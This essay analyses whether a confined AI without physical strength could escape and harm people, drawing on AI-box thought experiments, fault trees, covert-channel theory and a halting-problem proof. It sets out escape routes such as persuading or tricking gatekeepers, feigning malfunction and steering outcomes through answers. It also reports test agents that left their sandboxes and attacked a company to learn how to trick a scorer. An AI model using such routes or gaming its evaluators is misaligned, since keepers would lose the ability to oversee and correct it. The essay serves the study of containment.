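# Can an intelligent agent without physical strength escape confinement and harm people?

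## What confinement means for an agent that cannot use force

In the study of artificial intelligence, confinement means keeping an agent where it can affect the outside world only through the channels its keepers allow. It is often also called "containment" or "boxing". Writers usually picture a program on a sealed computer whose only link to the outside is a screen that shows its answers. The program cannot break down a door or take a hostage, and its keepers can cut the power at any time, so it is fair to ask why anyone would fear it.

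People who fear such a program point out that it can talk to its keepers, who can act physically on its behalf. Whether it can escape through talk and cleverness is a separate question from whether escaping would enable it to hurt people. The evidence comes from thought experiments, theorems about computer programs, role-playing games, the records of prisons, zoos and laboratories, and a series of incidents in 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems reached computers outside their test environments.

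Here, a physically weak agent is one that can reason and send messages but has no body, or too little strength to force its way out. Examples include a chatbot and an elderly prisoner among young guards.

### Vinge's house and the AI box

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described an early version of this worry at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He compared the machine to a person shut in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the person's own time, he argued, the person would surely come up with "helpful advice"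 that happened to set them free. The captive needs no force because the masters bring about the escape themselves by following the advice.

The prisoner in the story thinks a million times faster than its masters, so a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for them. Ten years of scheming would give them only about five minutes to read any advice and act on it, so the prisoner would have to wait much longer than "years". This does not necessarily defeat the argument, because Vinge guessed that a mind of this kind would last a few weeks of outside time, and three weeks outside is more than 57,000 years inside. But the speed only gives the prisoner more time to prepare, and does not make the masters open the door any sooner. Vinge also thought speed was the lesser part of superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human across nearly all intellectual tasks). He doubted that a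 dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years, would arrive at a single human insight.

Drexler's other proposal was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge objected on economic grounds that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the unrestricted one.

The name "AI box" dates from the following decade. Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, presents a short dialogue between a sceptic and a worrier. The sceptic would keep the AI in sealed hardware with one communications channel to its programmers, and says, "I can always just say no." The worrier replies that a mind cleverer than ours would make you want to say yes. Yudkowsky proposed to settle the matter with a game played over text chat, which he had already played twice. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *AI Boxing (Containment)* likewise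 says that the keepers must stop the machine both from acting on the world and from persuading them to let it out.

### Three ways out, and influence from inside

Real confinement involves more than the one channel and one guard that Yudkowsky's sceptic pictures. A channel is any path by which information or effects pass between the agent and the outside, including paths nobody planned. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses a definition of confinement that covers both planned and unplanned channels. It requires that the agent exchange no unauthorised information with the outside through "legitimate or covert channels". *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) gives the example of a metal box that shields a computer's radio emissions. A keeper who watched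 only the screen would never notice those emissions. An agent with no channels at all would be safe but useless. Even a machine that its makers disconnect completely for testing has to report the results to somebody.

A gatekeeper is a person with the authority or the means to let the agent out. The same person does not always have both. Yudkowsky remarks that where security is lax, an AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone, who has no authority to release it.

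A teenager grounded by her parents could get out without force in several ways. She could talk her father into lifting the punishment, or falsely tell him that her mother already has. This is a release, in which a person lets the agent out, knowingly or through deception. She could work out the code of the burglar alarm and slip past a system that was working as it should, which is a breach. If nobody locked the back door, she could walk out through it. This is a lapse, an escape in which the barrier was missing, left open or wrongly set up. She could also stay in her bedroom and use the phone her parents let her keep to get a friend to do what they grounded her for. This is influence from inside, in which the agent affects the outside world through permitted channels without escaping.

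The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Better locks don't help if the father can be persuaded, and making him firmer doesn't address the phone. The categories sometimes overlap. One investigator may call a hidden defect in a lock a breach, while another calls it a lapse. The useful test is whether the barrier was in place and working as the keepers had set it up. Influence from inside is probably the hardest of the four to close off, since the keepers hold the agent for its answers and opened the channel on purpose. Yudkowsky mentions a keeper who never agrees to open the box but accepts a complex blueprint from the machine inside it.

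### Why an agent might want more access

An agent can have a reason to escape even if it has no wish for freedom. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) illustrates this with a chess program. If its goal is to play good chess, it should try to keep its power on, because it can't play without it. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that a chess robot could also use more computing power, and even money to buy chess books and hire tutors. More information and more machines would help with most tasks, and confinement restricts access to both. The argument is weaker for small tasks. A program that has to add up a column of figures gains almost nothing from the internet, and might be shut down for trying to reach it. But the motive can be mundane. When some 700 AI agents under test joined an attack on an outside company in July 2026, their most common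 reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

### From confinement to harm

For a confined agent to deliberately hurt people, four things must happen. It must have a reason to act against its keepers. It must escape or act from inside. It must keep its access long enough to be able to do harm, unlike an escaped prisoner whom the police catch within an hour. Finally, people must be hurt, which doesn't follow from the first three, because an agent can be free for years without harming anyone. A confined program can also cause harm by accident, such as by giving mistaken medical advice, but that is not the problem confinement is meant to solve.

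Engineers draw such chains as fault trees. A fault tree starts from the outcome nobody wants and works downward through the events that could produce it, joining them at gates. At an AND gate every event below must occur. At an OR gate any one of them is enough. Barrett and Baum drew a tree for an extreme case, a global catastrophe that a superintelligence causes. Six conditions must all hold: such a machine is possible, somebody builds the self-improving program from which it grows, containment fails, human attempts to give it safe goals fail, it does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it. Take away any one and there is no catastrophe. ("Containment" has a wider sense for Barrett and Baum than for most writers. It includes limits on the machine's self-improvement and the use of other AIs to police it.)

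Further down, the branch on containing a finished superintelligence switches to OR logic, so containment fails if the builders never used any or if the machine escapes whatever they used. Builders might not use containment because they lack the ability, because they think it would not work, or because they want the machine to win. Barrett and Baum take several escape routes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The machine might persuade or trick a gatekeeper, act on the world in a way the designers did not foresee, or feign a malfunction so that its keepers temporarily suspend the barrier. Persuasion, trickery and the feigned malfunction are releases, an unforeseen way of acting on the world will usually be a breach, and a superintelligence that nobody tried to contain is the clearest kind of lapse.

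Barrett and Baum's tree has no separate branch for influence from inside confinement. They define containment by its purpose, which is to keep the machine from gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. Containment would therefore fail if a machine gained that advantage through its permitted answers, even if it never left. Someone using the tree as a checklist of escape routes could easily miss this possibility.

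If events are independent, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate, so four steps with a chance of one half each lead to harm one time in sixteen. At an OR gate, the chances of each event *not* happening multiply. If release, breach, lapse and influence from inside each had a one-in-ten chance, the chance of avoiding all four would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which leaves a 34% chance of at least one. Requiring more steps therefore helps the keepers, who need to block only one of them, while the agent benefits from having more possible routes.

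Barrett and Baum write in one sentence that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if superintelligence containment fails, but in the next that the machine must become superintelligent *and* be uncontained. This slip can change the answer a lot. If each event independently has a 50% chance, the OR reading gives 75% and the AND reading gives 25%. They surely need AND, because a machine that becomes superintelligent but stays confined has gained no advantage over anyone.

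Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to their tree. Baum and colleagues tried some estimates a year later, mostly to show how the method works. They put the chance of containment failure at 0.6 if Bostrom is right that a machine could hide its aims until it was strong, and at 0.5 if the AI researcher Ben Goertzel is right that it would give itself away first. They then weighted the two views, did the same for the two conditions about safe goals, treated the remaining three conditions as certain, and arrived at about 25% for catastrophe. They warn that they made the estimates with little effort and that 25% may be too high by several orders of magnitude, so it deserves no weight as a forecast. More generally, Lohn (2026) says in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts who give such probabilities are often offering best guesses, because there is little empirical evidence.

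The exercise still shows that the steps affect one another. Strict confinement limits a machine's contact with the people whose values it needs to learn, so a stronger box could make escape less likely but unsafe goals more likely. If it halved the chance of containment failure from 0.5 to 0.25 but doubled the chance of unsafe goals from 0.4 to 0.8, the product would remain 0.2 and the keepers would gain nothing. Baum and colleagues suggest that putting a large record of human decisions and ethical reflection inside the box with the machine might avoid this problem.

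### Repeated attempts

Keepers rarely face a single attempt. They hold an agent for years, or hold thousands of agents, and small chances accumulate. Let p be the probability of escape on one trial, where a trial might be a day in custody, a conversation or a test run. The agent stays in on that trial with probability 1 − p, and stays in through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one escape is therefore

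1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance of escape in each trial is p = 0.001, the chance of no escape in n = 1,000 trials is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. Adding up the thousand chances gives 1, which is the average number of escapes rather than the probability of one, because some runs of a thousand trials contain two or three escapes and others contain none. The chance of at least one escape is under 10% after 100 trials and above 99% after 5,000.

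To hold the risk of escape to 1% over a thousand trials, a keeper would need a p of about one in 100,000. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, it would take about 300,000 trials without an escape to be 95% confident that p is that low. For prisons, p can be estimated from the base rate of escapes, such as the number per 10,000 prisoner-years. No such record exists for a superintelligence, and the record of weaker agents may be a poor guide to a stronger one.

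The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which they often are not. Suppose 1,000 copies of one program run in identical boxes, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the design has a flaw the program can find. The chance of at least one escape is then 0.1% instead of 63%, but if one copy escapes, all 1,000 do. If we know only that each trial carries a 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 trials can be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%, depending on how the trials are correlated.

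An attempt's chance of success, p, can also depend on earlier attempts. Keepers who repair the enclosure after each attempt lower p, and an agent that remembers what failed raises it. Agents that can share what they learn also raise p for one another. The 700 attackers of July 2026 came from a group of about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment for running or testing a program). Greenblatt reports that they shared a message board, so within hours hundreds of them were using what one had found.

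## Thought experiments on whether intelligence can replace strength

There is no record of a captive superintelligence, so writers on both sides have reasoned from familiar pairs in which one party is much smarter than the other: people and lions, an adult and small children, a physicist and his cat. These comparisons lead to opposite answers, mostly because the smarter party has very different surroundings to work with in each.

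### The case that intelligence is enough

Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), loosely based on Bostrom's book, uses lions to answer sceptics who think that even a hostile machine would have no chance against us because it is "still just one program, sitting in a supercomputer somewhere". Lions are bigger, stronger and faster than people, and Alexander argues that intelligence is our only advantage over them. Yet we keep them in zoos, hunt them for sport and hold them near extinction. Enough lions could probably overpower tigers, he says, but no lion will ever be able to respond to what humans do, or even comprehend it. Alexander suggests that a superintelligence might have the same kind of advantage over us, because it would be as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond "a village idiot".

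The last step is weaker than it looks, because the lion comparison depends on a gap in intelligence like the one between species, and Alexander describes a gap like one between two humans. Elsewhere in the FAQ he offers a made-up scale on which chimps score 60, the village idiot 90 and Einstein 100. A machine as far above Einstein as Einstein is above the village idiot would score 110. Its lead over Einstein would be only a third of the village idiot's lead over a chimp, and a lead of that size did not give Einstein the control over other people that zookeepers have over lions. Alexander doesn't mean the numbers seriously, and machines that kept improving would not stop at 110. But the people in his example also had an advantage that a confined machine would lack, since they were free and could take their time building the zoos.

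In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a prisoner who is more intelligent than the captors. A disease has killed everyone over the age of five except you, and a group of kindergartners has locked you up and told you to help humanity flourish. They won't let you out to show them how to plant food, because they fear that you would overpower them and not return to your cell. You have to give them instructions instead, but you can't write any down until you have taught them to read. They also won't bring you power tools, because they don't understand them well enough to be sure you couldn't use them to break out. Tegmark bets that you would try to escape even if you shared the goal of helping the children, because their interference slows you down.

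Tegmark suggests that you might find a physical way out of the cell, especially if five-year-olds had built it. You might persuade a guard to open the door by arguing that everyone would be better off. Or you might ask for a harmless-looking object and use it to escape. In each case, he says, the jailers "haven't anticipated or guarded against" the method.

The story is flawed evidence about physically weak agents because an adult is much stronger than a five-year-old, and the children are right to worry that you would overpower them. A fairer version would make the prisoner an adult paralysed from the neck down. That adult would still have a decent chance of escaping, because five-year-olds understand speech, are used to doing what adults tell them and will soon need help finding food. But that chance would depend as much on the children's needs and habits as on the adult's intelligence.

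Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, also imagines five-year-olds, but as builders. In Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* (2018), he compares a confined superintelligence to a person "waking up in a prison built by a bunch of blind 5-year-olds". A clever enough machine might understand its constraints better than the people who designed them, and so find gaps that they missed. This argument works even if nobody ever speaks to the prisoner, but it does require that there be gaps. Intelligence would not help an engineer escape from a deep, smooth-sided well with nobody in earshot. Computer systems have far more parts than a well, though, and far more places where a mistake could go unnoticed, which favours Tallinn's argument.

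A human reader can follow all of these escape plans. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, worries about options that the weaker mind could not imagine beforehand or understand afterwards. He points out that no human can give an example of something humans could not imagine, so he makes ants the weaker mind and humans the stronger one. He then uses fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants to explore how ants might get humans to serve them.

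In one memoir the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and drop them beside ant colonies to spear them. The ants could not have forbidden this in advance, because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is. Two other memoirs come closer to confinement. In one, the humans may only give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are but cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus spreads through the colonies. In the other, the humans may act only in ways the ants would recognise, such as turning an infected ant away from its colony. They may not use an antifungal treatment, and many colonies collapse.

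Conitzer writes about how to instruct a superior mind and doesn't discuss escape, but the keepers of a confined machine would have the same difficulty as the ants. They would have to either reject any advice they don't understand, which loses much of the machine's benefit, or approve things they can't check. Alexander gives the example of a superintelligence in an airtight chamber deep in a cave. Once somebody asks it for a cancer cure, its keepers will be injecting millions of people with a chemical it designed.

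Conitzer acknowledges that the comparison is limited, since ants could never have brought such an arrangement about, and ants and humans both evolved, whereas people would build the AI. He also considers whether there is "not much further to go". An AI might understand every subject better than we do, but only at a level that a very talented person could almost reach in one subject after a lifetime of study. Its keepers could then understand its advice with a lot of effort and help. Conitzer finds it implausible that human brains are already near a limit, given how recently humans appeared. He takes more seriously the idea that language and culture could keep extending what we understand, though he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important lies beyond our understanding.

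### Hawking's cat and the emus

In a 2016 talk called *Superintelligence*, the software developer Maciej Cegłowski argued against the idea that intelligence can replace strength. He asked how Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, would get his cat into its carrier. Hawking could model the cat's behaviour, and could even have devoted his career to cats instead of physics, but he could do nothing if the cat didn't want to go. Cegłowski expected people to call the example unfair, and replied that an AI would also have no body at first and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants".

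Hawking couldn't persuade his cat to get into its carrier, but he could ask an assistant to pick the cat up. A confined program deals with people, who can understand and act on requests as the assistant can.

Cegłowski adds that a mind very different from ours might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat. This was a reasonable doubt in 2016. The AI systems built since then learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, which gave them much better information about people than Hawking had about cats.

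He then considers a stronger owner. He says Einstein was burly but would have had to use brute force on an unwilling cat, which might have fought back well. He concludes that even an AI with a body might struggle to make us do things. This argument is less convincing, because ordinary owners regularly get their cats to the vet.

The emus are a better example, since the humans had numbers and technology as well as intelligence. In 1932 the Australian army set out to massacre emus to help struggling farmers. In Cegłowski's comic account, motorised troops with machine guns lost to birds that avoided pitched battles and scattered. The real expedition was a handful of soldiers with two machine guns, and farmers and hunters later killed tens of thousands of emus for government bounties. Even so, the birds defeated the soldiers without any plan, because they were fast and spread out over a great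 deal of land. More intelligence would have helped the soldiers only if they had used it to find an easier way to reach the birds. The bounties were one such way, and they worked by getting other people to kill the emus.

### Whether intelligence is one thing, and whether more of it always helps

In an exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), the psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea of an all-purpose mental power. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this in a single number called general intelligence. Pinker accepts that number as a measure of differences between people, but compares it to a magazine's overall rating for cars. A car with a better engine often has a better sound system too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work,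 and Pinker considers a "supervehicle" with an enormous rating a fantasy. He makes the same point with Superman. Some machines fly and others detect X-rays, but they rely on different technologies, not on a single "superpower".

Aaronson answered that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said the same about computers, asking why one device should play music, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations. He also noted that the width of the birth canal and a limited energy supply restricted the human brain, so there is little reason to think it is near the physical limit. Pinker replied that even one task, such as driving, had turned out to be very hard, and that AI's successes had come from engineering aimed at particular problems. General-purpose language models have since weakened that reply, because a single model can write software, translate and give advice.

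Confinement may be unsafe even if Pinker is right, because an escape needs only one or two abilities. A machine that was brilliant at persuasion and poor at everything else could still be dangerous to a gatekeeper. Alexander agrees with Pinker that persuasion is a different skill from proving theorems, but thinks that a sufficiently superior mind might master both. Pinker's objection does mean that we can't assume a machine can talk anybody into anything just because it is a superb mathematician, so people have to test whether a given machine can persuade a guard.

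There may also be tasks at which nobody can do much better than humans. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe two ways this can happen. Some tasks are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses. Others are so hard that even a superintelligence could not be very good at them. Their main example of a hard task is predicting a chaotic system, which is one where small uncertainties grow exponentially. If δ is the error in today's measurement, Δ is the largest error that a forecast can tolerate and λ is the rate of growth, then the forecast stays useful for a time

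T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

How far ahead a forecaster can predict grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. If errors double every day and today's measurement is a thousand times more precise than the forecast needs to be, the forecast will stay accurate enough for about ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Making the measurement another million times more precise adds only about twenty days. Heninger and Johnson say that real weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when historical averages for the place give a better guess.

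They also apply the argument to people, though more tentatively. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but researchers haven't settled whether the whole brain does. If chaos makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, even a superintelligence would find it harder to gain "precise, long-term control" over a person.

Some commenters on the post were not persuaded. One pointed out that people cope with weather by preparing for whatever comes, and that good pinball players keep the ball where they can still control it. Another said that ordinary humans already manipulate one another very successfully. A con artist can watch how the victim responds and adjust, without having to predict every word. But a third commenter added that steering a chaotic system takes continual correction, and that the system drifts off course once contact is lost. If guards are like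 this, a long conversation is more dangerous than a single message, and a guard who promises something and then goes home for the night may well reconsider.

In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sorts the limits on human abilities into three kinds. People are limited in chess by computation, in writing by the task itself, and in medical research by a lack of knowledge. He and Kapoor think that most tasks are not like chess. Escaping probably involves all three kinds of limit. Searching a program for a flaw is similar to chess, so a faster mind should be much better at it. Composing an appeal to a guard is a kind of writing, and the best human writers may already be close to the limit. Learning what a particular guard fears or wants takes information, which a sealed machine may not have. Tegmark's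 fictional machine gets a recently widowed guard to break the rules, but its keepers had first given it a huge store of data from which it could learn who he was.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and say that humans get it more from tools than from raw intelligence. In their sense, people today are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before modern technology, although our brains are much the same.

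Humans with brains like ours lived alongside lions for a very long time before anyone had fences, rifles and trucks or built a zoo. If power comes from tools, then keepers can let a machine become very capable while withholding the tools. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend auditing, monitoring and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they describe "a long causal chain" between an increase in AI capability and its effects on society, and people can intervene along such a chain.

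These arguments support confinement but don't settle whether it would hold. A captive without tools may be able to get someone else to use theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor give that possibility little weight because they reject "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future", as quoted in the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026). The attack by 700 AI agents in July 2026 makes their position harder to defend.

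### One person among the lions

Alexander has an imagined sceptic raise the best objection to his argument. Human civilisation is dangerous to lions, the sceptic says, but lions would tear apart a single human who had nothing from which to make tools. Thousands of superintelligences with plenty of time could perhaps dominate us, but the sceptic doubts that one could do much harm.

He replies that a superintelligence would have something that the human among the lions lacks, namely "the entire context of human civilization and technology". It could manipulate people socially, and it could manipulate their machines. (His examples of what one person can do by speech or by code are Hitler and Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin.)

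Alexander's reply is good, but it concedes the sceptic's main point, which is that the human dies because intelligence is nearly useless without anything to work on. Cegłowski, Narayanan and Kapoor could probably all agree with him on that. Alexander says that the AI's surroundings would be richer.

The reply is also much stronger for a free AI than for a confined one. Alexander assumes an internet connection when he explains how a superintelligence might manipulate technology. Tallinn also assumed one at a dinner in Cambridge, described in Popular Science. When an older guest told him that an AI would need a body to take over, he answered that even from a basement he could do "a lot of damage" if he had an internet connection. Tallinn is probably right, but a keeper who takes confinement seriously would start by removing the connection.

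A confined AI without physical strength still has human keepers. A closer comparison would be a person in a lion enclosure with a zookeeper within earshot. The person cannot reason with the lions, so they shout to the zookeeper, who has the keys, a radio and a tranquilliser gun. For a confined AI, though, the people who might destroy it are also the only ones who can help it. They built it because they want something from it, which gives it something to bargain with, but they can also switch it off the first time it says something alarming.

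### One mind or an accumulated culture

Alexander calls intelligence our only advantage over lions, but the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance mainly to cultural learning. People copy skills from one another, improve them slightly and pass them on, until a group knows how to do things that none of its members could have worked out alone. He cites tests in which two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from others.

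Some of Henrich's evidence comes from explorers who got lost. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two well-stocked ships into the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped them near King William Island, where Inuit people had long known how to live, and all of Franklin's men died. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people had shown them that they could eat a fern called nardoo, but the explorers didn't use the traditional preparation that makes it safe, and they wasted away while eating it. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The men who died were intelligent adults with strong motives and months to think, but they died because they lacked the knowledge they needed.

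Cegłowski makes the same point with the castaways of the sitcom *Gilligan's Island*, who can't build a boat even though one of them is a brilliant professor. He says that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could make microchips again. The economist Glen Weyl goes further in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), saying that superintelligence already exists in the form of "corporations, democracies, religions, cultures". On that view, a single confined machine would face a superintelligence made up of everyone else.

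Unlike Franklin, a language model starts with a large share of humanity's written knowledge. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and gives this as a reason not to think of them primarily as intelligent agents. But if a model can also pursue goals, that information helps it when it is confined. Burke and Wills might have lived if they'd had the right information about nardoo. The Intel engineers would still have no factory, because a culture also consists of tools and of people who do the work, and a confined agent has to get those from outside.

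A confined program also might not be alone. If its keepers run a thousand copies and let them share information, the copies are closer to a small society than to one isolated person.

### How the examples differ

| Example | Can the other side understand language? | Tools or helpers within reach | Time available | Whose advantage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and lions in zoos | No | Fences, guns, vehicles | Many generations | A culture's | Humans dominate |
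| One human among lions | No | None | Minutes | One mind's | The human dies |
| Adult held by kindergartners | Yes | The children themselves | Weeks or more | One mind's, with an adult's education | The adult probably gets out |
| Hawking and his cat | No | None, if he has no assistant | Minutes | One mind's | The cat stays out |
| Australian soldiers and emus | No | Machine guns | Weeks | An army's | Most of the emus survive |
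| Tallinn in a basement | Yes | Anything that he can reach online | As long as he likes | One mind's, with the internet | He does "a lot of damage" |

The single minds that fail in this table face animals they can't talk to, with nobody to help and little time, while those that succeed deal with people. The emu example shows that tools and organisation don't guarantee success either, at least for an army willing to commit only limited resources.

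Keepers can control some of these conditions more than others. A guard must understand language to be useful, but keepers can decide which machines act on the agent's messages. An internet connection gives the agent much more power than a screen does, because a program that can place orders, move money or run code can have an effect without persuading anyone.

Speeding up a captive's thinking, as with Vinge's prisoner, doesn't speed up its keepers. According to The Spectator's review of their 2025 book on superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that a machine could do a thousand years of human thinking in a month, which is 12,000 times human speed. If a guard paused for ten seconds before typing, the machine would have the equivalent of 33 hours to plan its next line. But it would still have to wait to see how the guard reacted, so it would have no more chances to correct a mistake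 than a slower-thinking prisoner.

### What an analogy can establish

Only the zoo and emu examples in the table are historical. The rest are invented, and readers use common sense to decide how they would turn out. Common sense is probably reliable about a person among lions, but less so about a superintelligence, because nobody has encountered one.

One real case is enough to refute a general rule, so lions in zoos and the emus show that neither the physically stronger side nor the cleverer side must get what it wants. Comparing the cases also helps to identify the conditions that determine the result, which an engineer designing a box could then try to control.

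These examples can't be used to estimate a probability, because the writers picked them to make a point. Alexander could have chosen mosquitoes, which humans have never dominated even though their brains are far smaller than a lion's. Cegłowski could have chosen sheepdogs. Counting the stories on each side would measure only how inventive the writers were. The stories are equally compatible with a one-in-a-million chance of escape per attempt and a one-in-ten chance. Choosing between such figures requires counting failed attempts as well as successful ones, which is at least possible for real captives.

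## What theory says about keeping a program confined

Computer scientists studied confinement long before powerful AI existed, because people wanted to run programs they didn't trust. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who gives private data to someone else's service program. The customer could notice wrong answers, but would probably never find out if the program did its job perfectly and also passed the data to its owner. The confinement problem is how to run the program so that it can't leak the data.

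Lampson wants a method that stops any program from leaking, however malicious it is, even if some programs can no longer do their job under confinement. He points out that being confined is a constraint on a program while it runs, "not an intrinsic property of a program". A cage is likewise a constraint on a tiger, so a zoo can build a good one without being able to predict what the tiger would do if it got out.

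Some channels exist on purpose, such as the bill that the program's owner has to receive, which Lampson calls a legitimate channel. A covert channel is one "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. Burglars use a covert channel when they infer from a week of dark windows that a family is on holiday.

Lampson's simplest rule is total isolation, which forbids a confined program to call any other program. He considers this "quite impractical", because even ordinary requests to the supervisor (now usually called the operating system) can leak information. He proposes instead that the customer trust the supervisor to block the channels for leaks one by one. He thinks the number of channels is "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", though he doubts that anyone could rigorously identify all of them in a system of even moderate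 complexity. A keeper who has blocked every known channel therefore can't be sure that there are no others.

Blocking covert channels also slows the computer down. Lecture slides from Portland State University (2007) quote a 1975 paper by Steven Lipner, who thought that closing the covert channel carried a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Lampson's less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. How much this helps depends on what has to stay inside. At one bit per second, a 128-bit encryption key would leak in about two minutes, but an AI model that fills a terabyte would need about 250,000 years to send out a copy of itself.

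The program in Lampson's story has an accomplice outside, its owner, who is waiting for the data. A confined AI may have nobody outside who knows to listen, in which case a covert channel is of little use to it. But its keepers will certainly pay attention to it, because they want its answers.

### Useful answers are a channel

An answer of n bits can convey any one of 2^n messages. Ten yes-or-no answers can convey one of 1,024, and thirty can convey one of about a billion, enough to pick one molecule from a list of a billion.

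The number of bits a machine can convey doesn't measure how much harm it can do. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) study an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions, in *Thinking inside the box* and find that even this is hard to control. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested in the same year that keepers could restrict such a machine to answering yes or no. But suppose they ask it whether a bank will fail next week and publish the answer. If the answer is yes, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails. If the answer is no, they leave it there and the bank survives. Either answer would prove correct, so a machine with a perfect record could decide with one bit whether the bank fails.

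The bank question is dangerous because more than one answer would turn out to be right. If the keepers ask for the prime factors of a large number in increasing order, only one answer is right, and they can check it by multiplying. The machine can still refuse or delay, but it has no other choice to exploit. So keepers could get some useful work out of an oracle they distrust completely.

Most of what people want from a superintelligence isn't like factoring. In Alexander's example of the cancer cure, there may be many molecules that work. If there are 1,024, the machine's choice among them can carry ten bits of information, and the keepers can't tell why it chose the one it did. They could test the molecule on animals and then on volunteers, as drug companies do. Such trials are good at catching a drug that makes people ill within months but worse at catching one that harms them twenty years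 later. They also aren't designed to catch a drug that was made to pass them.

The keepers could also decide never to use the machine's answers. But even perfect isolation would protect people only from that machine, and as Alexander notes in the *Superintelligence FAQ*, other teams might then build their own superintelligences.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that people should first create advanced AI in a simulated world, where they could study its behaviour before giving it access to ours. But he argued that a completely leakproof simulation is impossible, or at least pointless, because its makers have to observe it, and anything they observe is information that has got out. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, draws on Chalmers to argue that information also has to go in, because a machine that knows nothing about the real world can't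 help with any real problem.

Chalmers's argument rules out zero leakage, but leakage comes in degrees. A visitor who looks at a tiger through thick glass receives information from it, but the tiger still can't get out. Chalmers thought simulated worlds were worth using for early systems. He expected them to fail against a mind far beyond ours, mostly because it would understand human psychology well enough to persuade us to let it out. His concern was therefore more about the gatekeepers than the computers. He also wanted keepers to give the machine as little information about humans as possible, but developers have since trained language models on human writing.

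### The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases its proof on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop when run on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm can answer it correctly for every program and every input.

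In a version of Turing's argument, we assume that an algorithm can correctly predict whether any program will eventually stop. We could then write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code, and then runs forever if the algorithm predicts that it will stop, or stops if the algorithm predicts that it will run forever. The algorithm would be wrong about that program, so it can't be right about every program.

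Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. To contain it, they say, the keepers need two functions:

Harm(R, D): return TRUE if running R on D would harm people, and FALSE otherwise.

Control(R, D): block R if Harm(R, D) is TRUE, and let it run if Harm(R, D) is FALSE.

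Harm must always finish and must always be right. To prove that no such function can exist, they construct a program that takes any program T and any input I:

HaltHarm(T, I): run T on I, and then harm people.

T is assumed to run in isolation, so it can't hurt anybody by itself. HaltHarm reaches its second step only if T halts on input I, so it harms people if T halts and is harmless if T runs forever.

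When Harm checks whether HaltHarm will hurt anyone on input (T, I), it returns TRUE if T halts on I and FALSE if T runs forever. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm can't exist, and Control can't work without it.

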